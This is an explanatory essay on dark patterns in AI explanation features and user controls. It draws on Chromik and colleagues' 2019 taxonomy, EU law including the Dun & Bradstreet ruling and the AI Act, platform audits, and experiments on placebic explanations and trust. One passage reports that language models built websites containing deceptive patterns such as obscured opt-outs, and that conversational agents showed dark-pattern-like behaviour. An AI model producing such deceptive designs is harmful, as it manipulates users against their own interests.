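# Dark patterns of explainability, transparency and user control in intelligent systems

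## What the term means and the argument behind it

A dark pattern of explainability is a feature that seems to explain a system's decisions, open them to inspection or give users some say over them, but that its designers built to benefit someone else at the users' expense. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea of a dark pattern from interface design to intelligent systems. One of its examples is an online advertisement with a link that reads "Why was this recommended to me?" Clicking the link opens the explanation in one browser tab and the advertiser's page in another, so the advertiser gets a visit from someone who only wanted to know why the advertisement was there.

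The explanation in that first tab could be completely accurate, because the trick is in what the click does. Chromik and colleagues allow that an explanation can be dark in its wording or in how the interface presents it.

### The vocabulary

An intelligent system is software that makes or recommends decisions by methods its users cannot readily inspect. Examples include a shop's recommender, a route planner and a model that scores loan applicants. The decision-subject is the person the system makes decisions about or for. The system's owner is usually a company, and the relationship between the owner and the decision-subject matters most here.

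An explanation facility is the part of the interface that shows users why the system did what it did. It may be a sentence, a chart or a reference to similar cases. Transparency means making the system's workings or data open to inspection. Inspecting many machine-learning models would not help a layperson much, so designers often supply a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision, often by a simpler model or as a separate text. It may only approximate the real cause. User control means the settings and actions that let users change or refuse what the system does, such as telling a route planner to stop choosing for them.

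The interface designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Chromik and colleagues quote his definition of it as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things" by people who understand human psychology and "do not have the user's interests in mind". Brignull contrasted such designs with "honest" interfaces, which put users first even when that reduces revenue. Dark patterns deceive for profit and, in his account, stay within the law.

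A dark pattern is deliberate, unlike an anti-pattern, which is a poor solution that designers keep using although a better one exists. An explanation written in statistical jargon is an anti-pattern if the engineer never thought of the reader, but the same text is a dark pattern if a company picks it because it expects readers to give up. Intent also separates dark patterns from the unintended harms that *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes.

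Chromik and colleagues do not apply Brignull's definition consistently. They point out that when a model has hundreds of input variables, an explanation listing all of them is too long to read, while one listing only a few may skew the reader's picture of the system. They call both outcomes dark patterns, but by Brignull's definition neither necessarily is, because even a well-meaning designer has to choose one or the other. Any usable explanation of a complicated model leaves things out, so whether it is a dark pattern depends on why the designer left out those particular things, which can rarely be determined from the interface alone.

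### The argument of 2019

The authors, Michael Chromik, Malin Eiband, Sarah Theres Völkel and Daniel Buschek, were all at LMU Munich. Chromik and colleagues wrote the paper for the Explainable Smart Systems Workshop at IUI 2019, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. They imagined their examples, and sorted them under five categories that Colin Gray and colleagues had drawn up for interface design in general. They audited no products and ran no study with users. They offer the patterns as possible ones, meant to provoke thought, so the paper stands or falls with its argument:

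1. Owners and decision-subjects want different things from an explanation. A decision-subject may want to know which factors counted in their own case. For the owner, the algorithm is often part of the business model. Chromik and colleagues imagine a credit system that shows the bank's employee only reasons nobody could contest, so as to protect the company's reputation.
2. Honest explanation is expensive. Turning a complex model into something readable is a hard technical problem, and a company may see no revenue from solving it. A truthful account may also damage the company's reputation or give away a competitive advantage.
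3. A legal duty to explain does not remove the conflict, because a company can meet the duty in form and leave people no wiser. The comparison is with cookie settings on websites that live from advertising, which offer a choice and make it tedious to exercise. Forcing companies to explain by law, the authors wrote, "will most likely not result in meaningful explanations for users".
4. Some owners will therefore build explanations that deceive. The authors put this more cautiously, as a "danger" and a "risk".

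Conflicting interests and high costs do not lead to deception by themselves, because a company that would rather not disclose its reasoning can say nothing. Silence costs less than a deceptive explanation and avoids the risk of being caught in a false statement. Something therefore has to make silence unattractive, and in the argument as written, that is mainly the law.

The prospect of gaining users' trust could also lead companies to offer misleading explanations. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanation facilities increase users' trust, and a warning from other researchers that meaningless or misleading explanations might do the same. If so, a company has a reason to offer an explanation even where no law requires one, but no particular reason to make it true. They mention this as background and do not develop it much, but it is arguably the stronger argument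 for their conclusion because it does not depend on how legislators and regulators behave.

By either route, the premises establish that owners have a motive and an opportunity to deceive, but not that any of them do. Without lying, even an owner with every reason to avoid candour could publish a vague but true statement, a technical text that nobody finishes, or, in the many cases where the truth is harmless, an honest account. Getting caught in a lie would also damage the owner's reputation, which is one of the things the owner was trying to protect. Finding out how often companies choose deception anyway would require real products with such features and some evidence of what their designers intended. Experiments would be needed to test whether the features change what people trust or do.

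Chromik and colleagues draw a less obvious consequence from the legal duty. If people know that the law requires explanations of automated decisions, and a company hides its explanation deep in the profile settings, users who don't see it may conclude that no algorithm was involved. The duty to explain could then leave people more mistaken than they would be without it.

### What the law now asks of an explanation

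The claim about legal duties is the easiest of the four steps to check today, because European law has changed a good deal since 2019.

Chromik and colleagues assumed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had required companies to offer a right to explanation since 2018, but this was disputed at the time. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" is in recital 71, part of the preamble. Among the operative provisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Article 22(3) lists rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, describes the right as "widely debated". An opinion article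 published by AlgoSoc shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act also contrasted the GDPR's ambiguity with the AI Act's more explicit wording.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment settled the point. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the score was produced. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, rejected CK's application, saying the company had already met its obligation. CK challenged the city's decision in the Administrative Court in Vienna,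 which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The information the company gave CK was thin and, more seriously, the Vienna court saw clear indications that it was "contrary to the facts". It showed her to have very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. But the Court of Justice treated the discrepancy as still to be established, and its judgment contains no finding that anyone meant to mislead CK.

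The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step of the process in detail satisfies this requirement. For profiling such as CK's, the judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally let trade secrets override the right of access.

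This goes against the third premise as Chromik and colleagues stated it. They feared explanations that comply with the law and tell people nothing. For decisions within the Court's ruling, an unintelligible explanation no longer complies, and an untrue one does not either. (A deliberately false account of a credit decision would now also break the law, which fits awkwardly with Brignull's idea that dark patterns stay inside it.)

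The ruling does much less to help CK check the company's explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that the account could be verified. The Court of Justice did not adopt these demands as the standard. The judges had in mind statements like "a longer time at the same address would have reversed the refusal", and an applicant cannot tell from reading such a statement whether it is true. Supervisory authorities can find out, since the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need, but somebody has to prompt them to look. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in CK's case and the Court of Justice's answer, and in that time a public authority accepted the explanation that a court had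 already found inadequate. One litigated case is poor evidence of what companies usually do, but it does show that the gap between formal and real compliance has occurred in practice.

The GDPR right is also narrow. It covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a contract can qualify. Showing an advertisement with a "Why was this recommended to me?" link ordinarily would not, nor would most of what the shops and route planners do in the 2019 examples. BEUC notes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains its own right to explanation, and regards the different versions as complementary safeguards.

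Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right misses, because it can apply even when a human took part in the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page (wording as of July 2026), the right belongs to people affected by a decision that an organisation based on output from a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the listed areas.

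Article 86 does not include the GDPR judgment's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied". BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning carries over, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve the same fundamental rights. That seems plausible, but BEUC is an advocacy group, and nobody has yet been able to use Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR would normally govern a purely automated credit refusal.

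Nobody has been able to use the right in Article 86 because the rules it depends on do not apply yet. The general application date of the AI Act was 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, did not postpone Article 86. It did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Until then, there are no high-risk systems to which the right can apply. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) slides, prepared for national delegations, acknowledged that under the draft, provisions such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The same reasoning applies to the adopted text.

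Even after December 2027, the Act will cover systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. An employer who installs a recruitment tool in 2027 and never changes its design may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. BEUC warns that, without official guidelines, the right to an explanation risks becoming "a purely formal obligation". BEUC is campaigning for those guidelines, so it has an interest in making this prediction. But Chromik and colleagues made nearly the same prediction about the GDPR seven years earlier, and no court has yet ruled on whether it holds for the AI Act.

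### Wrong about the system, or wrong about the world

CK's dispute raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the company told her truthfully how it arrived at her rating. The second is whether the rating was right, that is, whether she could afford €10 a month.

An explanation can mislead about the system without misleading about the world, and vice versa. It misleads about the system when it misstates how the output came about, and about the world when it leads people to believe a false output or reject a true one. A lender might accurately explain that it marked an applicant down for her address, even though she would have repaid the loan. It might also turn down someone who would have defaulted, and give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. If a program that labels news stories as true or false backs a wrong label with a fluent, invented reason,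 the reader comes away with a false belief about the news. Whether the reason matches the program's internal workings matters much less to that reader than it did to CK.

The legal duties above concern the system. The Court of Justice treated the right to check whether one's personal data are correct as separate from the right to an explanation, with its own basis in Article 15. A company that truthfully explains a mistaken score has met its duty to explain. The explanation is supposed to help with the mistake indirectly, by giving the person what they need to contest the decision.

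The two kinds of misleading explanation also require different evidence. To show that an explanation misleads about the system, a researcher needs access to the system, or at least enough of its outputs to test the stated reasons. To show that it misleads about the world, the researcher needs to know the facts and measure what people believe after reading it. An experiment on one kind therefore provides little evidence about the other. Some dark patterns don't depend on a misleading explanation at all. For example, the link that also opens the advertisement works just as well when the explanation behind it is true.

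## The five kinds of pattern, tested on real systems

In 2018, Gray and colleagues derived their five categories from twelve types of dark pattern that Brignull had identified. Chromik and colleagues asked how a designer could apply each category to an explanation or a control setting. They gave fifteen examples, seven about the wording of explanations and eight about the interface around them. The division is loose, since a preselected "hide explanations" option counts as wording.

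| Category | Pattern | What the user meets |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging: diverting people from what they set out to do, sometimes repeatedly | Restricted dialogue | A route planner offers to choose the route. The only answers are "Not now" and "OK". |
| | Hidden interaction | A click on the explanation link also opens the advertiser's page. |
| Obstruction: making a task needlessly hard so that people give up | Information overload | The explanation names a "naive Bayes classifier" and runs to seven pages. |
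| | Nebulous prioritisation | The explanation lists a few "important" factors and leaves out the sensitive ones. |
| | Hidden access | The explanation sits deep in the profile settings, with no link beside the recommendation. |
| | Nested details | "You seem to be interested in fashion" is the top layer, and anything fuller takes many more clicks. |
| | Hampered selection | Users must switch on explanations for every product category separately. |
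| Sneaking: hiding, disguising or delaying relevant information | Explanation marketing | A map justifies a route by naming shops along it that the user has visited. |
| | Explanation surveys | The system asks for feedback on its explanation, and the company uses the answers for something else. |
| Interface interference: arranging the screen to favour certain actions | Unfavourable default | An investment app preselects "hide explanations" at sign-up and calls this uncluttering. |
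| | Limited view | The explanation covers the main content, so people close it. |
| | Competing elements | Opening the explanation of a booking offer starts a countdown on the price. |
| Forced action: demanding one action before allowing another | Forced data exposure | Users get a personal explanation only if they hand over more data, such as their social connections. |
| | Forced dismissal | A pop-up explanation hides the results, and the system treats closing it as a permanent refusal. |
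| | Tit for tat | A shop explains its recommendation only after the customer has ordered. |

A countdown or a badly placed pop-up mostly irritates people, and Chromik and colleagues expect irritated users to switch explanations off. Nebulous prioritisation instead gives people who do read the explanations a wrong idea of the system and no reason to look further.

The examples also differ in how likely it is that the designer meant well. It is hard to see how the second browser tab serves the user. But many well-meaning designers put detail behind links, ask for feedback or keep a dashboard uncluttered, and a shop that says it has too little data to explain a recommendation may be telling the truth.

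Chromik and colleagues add one more pattern in their discussion, social pressure, which uses information about other people without their consent. In one example, Bob sees an advertisement for diet products with the explanation "Ask Alice about this" and is annoyed with Alice, who knows nothing about it. In another, Alice's boss gets a recommendation for a lingerie shop with the explanation that Alice might like it. Alice suffers in both cases, although she never reads either explanation.

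Their credit system that gives a bank's employee only incontestable reasons also involves a third person. The system misleads the employee, who passes the reasons on to the applicant in good faith. The applicant would gain nothing by pressing the employee for a better answer, because the employee doesn't have one.

### A true explanation that misleads

To illustrate nebulous prioritisation, suppose a lender's model has 200 inputs and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. An average applicant scores 620. One applicant loses 5 points for income, 4 for a short time in the current job, 3 for holding many credit cards and 30 for a recent divorce, and the other 196 inputs cancel out. The applicant scores 578, so the lender refuses. (Family and relationship status are the kind of sensitive factor that Chromik and colleagues had in mind.) In the refusal letter, the lender says that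 the decision rests on "factors such as your income, your time in your current job and the number of credit cards you hold".

Every statement in the letter is true. The model used all three factors, all three lowered the score, and "such as" means the list may be incomplete. Yet an applicant with average values on all three would still have scored only 590. Without the penalty for the divorce, the score would have been 608 and the lender would have approved the loan. People usually assume that a short list of reasons gives the main ones, so this applicant may well spend a year closing card accounts and will not think to challenge the lender's use of marital status.

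An auditor who checked each stated factor against the model would find nothing wrong. A better test is whether changing the stated factors would change the outcome, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. But the lender could pass even that test without mentioning the divorce. A large enough pay rise might add the 22 points needed to reach 600, so the lender could truthfully write that a higher income would have led to approval.

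### Whether the label still separates good from bad

Listing all 200 inputs would avoid the omission but cause information overload. Chromik and colleagues count both the full list and the skewed short one as dark patterns, so the label seems to fit every explanation of a large model and, if so, can't be used to separate good explanations from bad. They left the question of which explanations help users most to future studies.

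One reply is to layer the detail, with a short summary first and the full list a click below. That is probably good practice, but it also describes nested details. Whether it is a dark pattern depends on how many clicks the full list takes and whether the summary misleads people who stop there. A complete list on page two does little for the divorced applicant if page one is still about credit cards.

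A lender could instead commit to a stated rule for choosing which reasons to give, such as listing the five inputs that lowered the score most, largest effect first. The letter would then have to begin with the divorce. This seems the most promising of the replies because anyone with access to the model could check whether the lender had followed the rule, without knowing what its designers intended. But the lender could still game the rule by splitting marital history into ten small inputs so that none of them makes the list, and it would presumably choose the rule knowing what it leaves out.

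A memo telling staff to keep divorce out of the letters would prove intent and make the design a dark pattern by anybody's definition, but outsiders hardly ever see such memos. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) reviewed 27 articles on harmful AI interfaces and dropped intent from their test, partly because it is so hard to discern. They count a design feature as harmful if it has a negative impact. That suits a regulator who mainly wants the harm to stop, but it puts careless and dishonest engineers in the same category, whereas the 2019 argument was about owners who have a motive to deceive.

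Intent is even harder to use as a test when software generates its own interfaces, because there may be no written evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies and found behaviour resembling dark patterns in conversational agents whose designers had no malicious intent. In one of the studies, language models built websites from neutral prompts, and the sites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as an obscured opt-out.

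It seems best to keep the term "dark pattern" for designs with some evidence of purpose, and to describe other designs by their effects. Most of what researchers have found in real products is evidence of effects.

### Audits of explanations on Facebook and TikTok

Facebook had something very like two of the patterns before Chromik and colleagues imagined them. According to *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018), which called for reforms, the explanation attached to an advertisement gave only the two most innocuous targeting criteria. These were usually location and age, even when the advertiser might have used something much more personal. People who wanted to opt out of interest-based advertising had to delete their interests one at a time from a panel that could hold hundreds. The panel left out some of Facebook's inferences about them, such as their income range or the value of their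 home.

The first practice closely resembles nebulous prioritisation, and the second is hampered selection. Explanations that repeatedly show the most harmless criteria look like somebody's choice, but the displayed criteria alone are not enough to tell who made it or why.

By 2024 the explanations were uninformative, possibly for a different reason. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users, along with the text behind "Why am I seeing this ad?". They expected the explanations for local advertisements, such as property listings or events in one town, to mention the place or something the user had done. But for 67% of these advertisements, the explanation contained only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States.

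Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's newer targeting tools are responsible. Advertisers no longer have to specify an audience because a machine-learning system picks the people, so an explanation that lists the advertiser's choices has almost nothing to list. This remains a hypothesis because they could not tell which advertisements had used the tools. If it is right, the explanations were true but, much like the lender's letter, left out what had actually selected the reader. Meta may simply have changed its targeting without updating the explanations. That would still be a decision about priorities, but weaker evidence of deception than a list deliberately kept harmless.

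Some of TikTok's explanations were false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts and compared TikTok's stated reasons for recommending videos with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, which do little to explain why TikTok recommended the video to that user.

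The statement about comments was false, and none of the fifteen patterns covers simply giving a false reason. (Tit for tat comes closest, if the shop lies about lacking data.) The taxonomy therefore omits one of the clearest failures in a deployed explanation facility. The false statement also seems unlikely to have been deliberate, since users can remember whether they have commented on anything. A crude template or a software fault would produce the same result, and an outside audit cannot tell these causes apart.

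Users' impressions are not much help in finding such faults. In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) used a vignette experiment in which 120 people judged the explanation approaches of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

### Controls that do little, and one that works

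Controls are easier to test than explanations, because researchers can use them and measure the results. The largest such test, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), examined YouTube using data that 22,722 volunteers shared through a tool built by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. In a randomised experiment, participants rejected videos they did not want, and the researchers counted how often YouTube then recommended similar ones. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

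Mozilla called the overall effect "meager". The measure is somewhat unfair to YouTube, because it counts a similar video from another channel as a failure of "Don't recommend channel", which isn't meant to block other channels. That objection doesn't apply to "Not interested", which was the least effective of the four buttons. Mozilla was also campaigning for better controls and collecting petition signatures, but that is no reason to doubt the counts. The experiment did not examine why the buttons had so little effect.

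Castleman and Korolova ran a smaller experiment on Facebook's "See less" setting. When users choose it for a topic, Facebook tells them they "won't get as many ads about that topic". The researchers had 74 people use it for parenting or weight control, and compared them with people who had not. The table gives the average share of ads related to the topic before the change and about two weeks later, counting partly related ads as half.

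| Topic | Used "See less" | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 16.3% → 13.9% | 13.0% → 19.1% |
| Weight control | 3.8% → 11.4% | 2.9% → 16.1% |

Neither topic showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, which is a stronger claim than the data support. For both topics, people who used the setting ended up with a smaller share of related advertisements than people who didn't, and a study with 74 users of the setting and at most 22 advertisements per person could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no related advertisements to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which may be why the shares for weight control rose in both groups. The study does show that participants kept getting unwanted advertisements, and that the explanations for these advertisements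 mostly didn't indicate why.

TikTok's "Not Interested" button worked when tested, which makes it the main counterexample to the idea that such controls are for show. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created automated accounts in the mobile app, trained some of them to receive cooking videos, and copied their viewing histories so that accounts with the same past could behave differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". This last share was 84.4% lower than for accounts that kept watching, and statistically no different from that in a new account's feed.

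The button works, but TikTok put it where many people will not look. It appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video, which makes it a good example of hidden access. TikTok may prefer that people don't use it, but it could equally have wanted to keep the screen clear.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that unwanted topics could come back. They repeated the experiment fifteen times across cooking, fitness and sports betting, then had some accounts stop pressing the button and watch the topic again. In five of the fifteen runs, these accounts received significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept pressing it. This is limited evidence against TikTok, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again gives the system a fair reason to show more of them. The topic's return would matter more for someone trying to stay away from gambling.

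The results for TikTok and YouTube are not directly comparable. Automated accounts press the button every time, which few people would do, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may see much less benefit. Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that they depend heavily on the auditors' methods and on the state of the platform at the time.

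Some controls work but make users give up another feature. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which users who wanted to keep their conversations out of model training had to give up their chat history. The alternative was a request that OpenAI had buried on a help page, and none of the study's participants managed to complete it.

### Whether a fake control would pay

A company might have a reason to add a control that doesn't work if having it made people happier. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018) with a slider that supposedly set the popularity of posts in a Twitter feed but actually shuffled them. People with the slider were about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people without one.

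A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, another button or no control at all. Vaccaro was also one of the researchers. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 when rescaled to seven points. Of the people who had the fake slider, 28% touched it. Among those who did, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found a similarly small effect. These results suggest that a fake control creates very little goodwill toward a company, at least within a minute, although a weak control may still benefit the company if it keeps people watching what they would otherwise have blocked.

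Hsu and colleagues also recall two cases from real products. In one, Facebook let users restrict data sharing to "Friends Only" but kept passing their data to third-party apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. The setting did not work as its name implied, but the settlement alone does not establish what its designers intended.

Intent is much clearer in the other case. In an experiment around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores, without their informed consent. People who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as people who saw a low one. OkCupid deliberately deceived its users about an algorithm's output. This is close to what Chromik and colleagues feared, but the company falsified the recommendation itself rather than an explanation of it.

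### Paying for explanations with advertising

Explanation marketing may become an open business model. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) observe that explanations for consumers are still rare, and suggest that a major reason is the lack of a way to make money from them. They propose an "explanation platform" on which advertisers bid in real time for the space beside an explanation. In their hiring example, a rejected applicant learns that listing the programming language Python on the CV would have led to an interview. A firm that sells Python courses would have good reason to bid for that space.

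This would answer the complaint that honest explanations cost money and bring none in. An advertisement beside an explanation need not deceive anyone if readers can tell the two apart. Chromik and colleagues were worried about advertisements disguised as explanations.

The explanation now has a market value that depends on its content. The lender in the earlier example could truthfully attribute the refusal to the borrower's income or to the divorce, and would have a reason to mention whichever attracted the higher bid. Greene and colleagues also describe a "spam explanation", to which the provider adds unnecessary factors so that it will sell for more. The applicant who only needed Python might also be told about a management certificate. The researchers call the idea a double-edged sword, and used real credit data to simulate some of the risks. A rule that fixed the content of each explanation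 before the auction would remove the incentive to pad it or pick a lucrative reason, but lenders and employers could still earn money each time they turned someone down.

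## Empty explanations and harm without intent

A spam explanation at least gives real factors, whereas a placebic explanation has the form of a reason but carries no information, as in "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A company might write such a sentence to stop people asking questions, or an engineer might write it because the screen had space for an explanation. In either case, if the sentence raises trust, people can end up with unwarranted trust, which the system's real behaviour does not justify, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

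### Requests at a copying machine

The idea comes from a field experiment in social psychology, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

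| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script in which they accept any reason, and consider its content only when they would lose something by agreeing. If this is right, an empty explanation might persuade people to accept a film recommendation but should not persuade them to accept a loan refusal.

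The evidence for this is thin. Each figure in the small-favour column comes from only 15 or 16 people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives a standard error of 14 percentage points for the 33-point gap between 60% and 93%, and 19 points for the difference between the effects for small and large favours, which is also 33 points. He also quotes the abstract of a partial replication from 1985, in which the psychologist Folkes used somewhat different requests and did not reproduce the result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

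### Empty reasons in software

Eiband and Buschek, two of the four people who wrote the 2019 paper on dark patterns, tried the same idea on software that year. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), they and their colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that mentioned calories and the system's certainty, and ten saw placebic ones.

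Two of the ten people who received no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group given placebic explanations and all ten in the group given real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. For the salad, a gap of none against four would arise by chance about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test, calculated here from their counts). The difference in reported trust is harder to attribute to chance, but the placebic texts were not quite empty. One gave a vacuous reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but also promised people that the recommended meal would work best for them. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad all said that they wanted the best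 result for the mother. The people without explanations apparently never saw this promise, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the empty reason.

Eiband and colleagues worried that companies could use the effect to deceive people. They also suggested an innocent use, in which an empty explanation serves as a placeholder for new users until the system has enough data to give a real one, but the user would read the same sentence in both cases.

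A larger experiment gives less reason to think that empty explanations please people. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim their Social Security pension. After each of ten practice problems, every participant saw the right answer. A third of the participants also read an "actionable" explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual. The rest got no explanation.

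In a later test without help, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The placebic group did significantly worse than the actionable group and no better than the group without explanations. Yet the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the software agent. A company that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey could therefore keep using unhelpful ones in good faith.

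Shymanski and colleagues also expected placebic explanations to leave people more satisfied than no explanation, but found no such effect. They compared only satisfaction with the practice session, because it made no sense to ask people about an agent that had told them nothing.

### When explanations lower trust

Other experiments found no gain in trust even from real explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed data from 286 people who judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with the output of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw highlights on the four words that most influenced its output, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights.

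The researchers checked the highlights for fidelity, which is how often an explanation, used as a model, gives the same outputs as the system it explains. When they fed the best classifier only the four decisive words, it repeated its original verdict 98% of the time, against 74% for four random words. (High fidelity does not make an explanation faithful, in the sense of reporting what actually produced the output. A rule about postcodes could reproduce nearly all the decisions of a model that really used income.)

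Highlighting never raised people's reported trust. For the best classifier, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either kind. For the middling one, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful ones made no difference. Yet when the best classifier made a mistake, people who had been right on their own switched to its wrong verdict 6% of the time without highlights, 17% with random ones and 36% with faithful ones. Each condition had only about 32 people, each of whom saw roughly one such mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the switching measure ambiguous.

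If the pattern is real, the honest explanation did the most damage. It described the system accurately but helped to mislead people about the world. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) makes the general point that engineers try to make explanations accurate, but explaining a wrong output may inadvertently mislead people, especially when they have trouble judging the output themselves.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested how bogus explanations, their term for plausible but unfaithful ones, affected people guessing whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none.

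Even true and complete explanations can make people less confident. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) showed 104 people scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of what the machine did, another read shorter ones about why it did one thing instead of another, and a third read none. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not statistically significant. People's belief that the machine had done the right thing did fall significantly in two of the six scenarios. The shorter explanations produced more trust than the full ones for both machines, so the length may have put people off.

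Together, these experiments don't support the idea that any explanation increases trust. It may matter that four random words in a tweet look like nonsense to any reader while a smooth sentence about an algorithm does not, but nobody has tested this directly.

### A robot that thinks aloud in numbers

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech coined the term "explainability pitfall" for a negative effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Such pitfalls can lead people to act against their own interests or rely too much on a system.

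Their example comes from an experiment they had run with other colleagues. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but "thought out loud" in different ways. One gave reasons in plain English, and another described its actions without reasons. The third displayed only Q-values, numbers that represent the robot's estimates of how good each available action is. Nobody told participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

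People with a background in AI rated this robot the least understandable and still thought it more intelligent. They associated mathematics with logical thinking, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later, for example to diagnose errors. They couldn't have, because a Q-value does not indicate why one action is better than another. People without an AI background also thought the robot intelligent, but because they could not understand it. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and had not expected either reaction.

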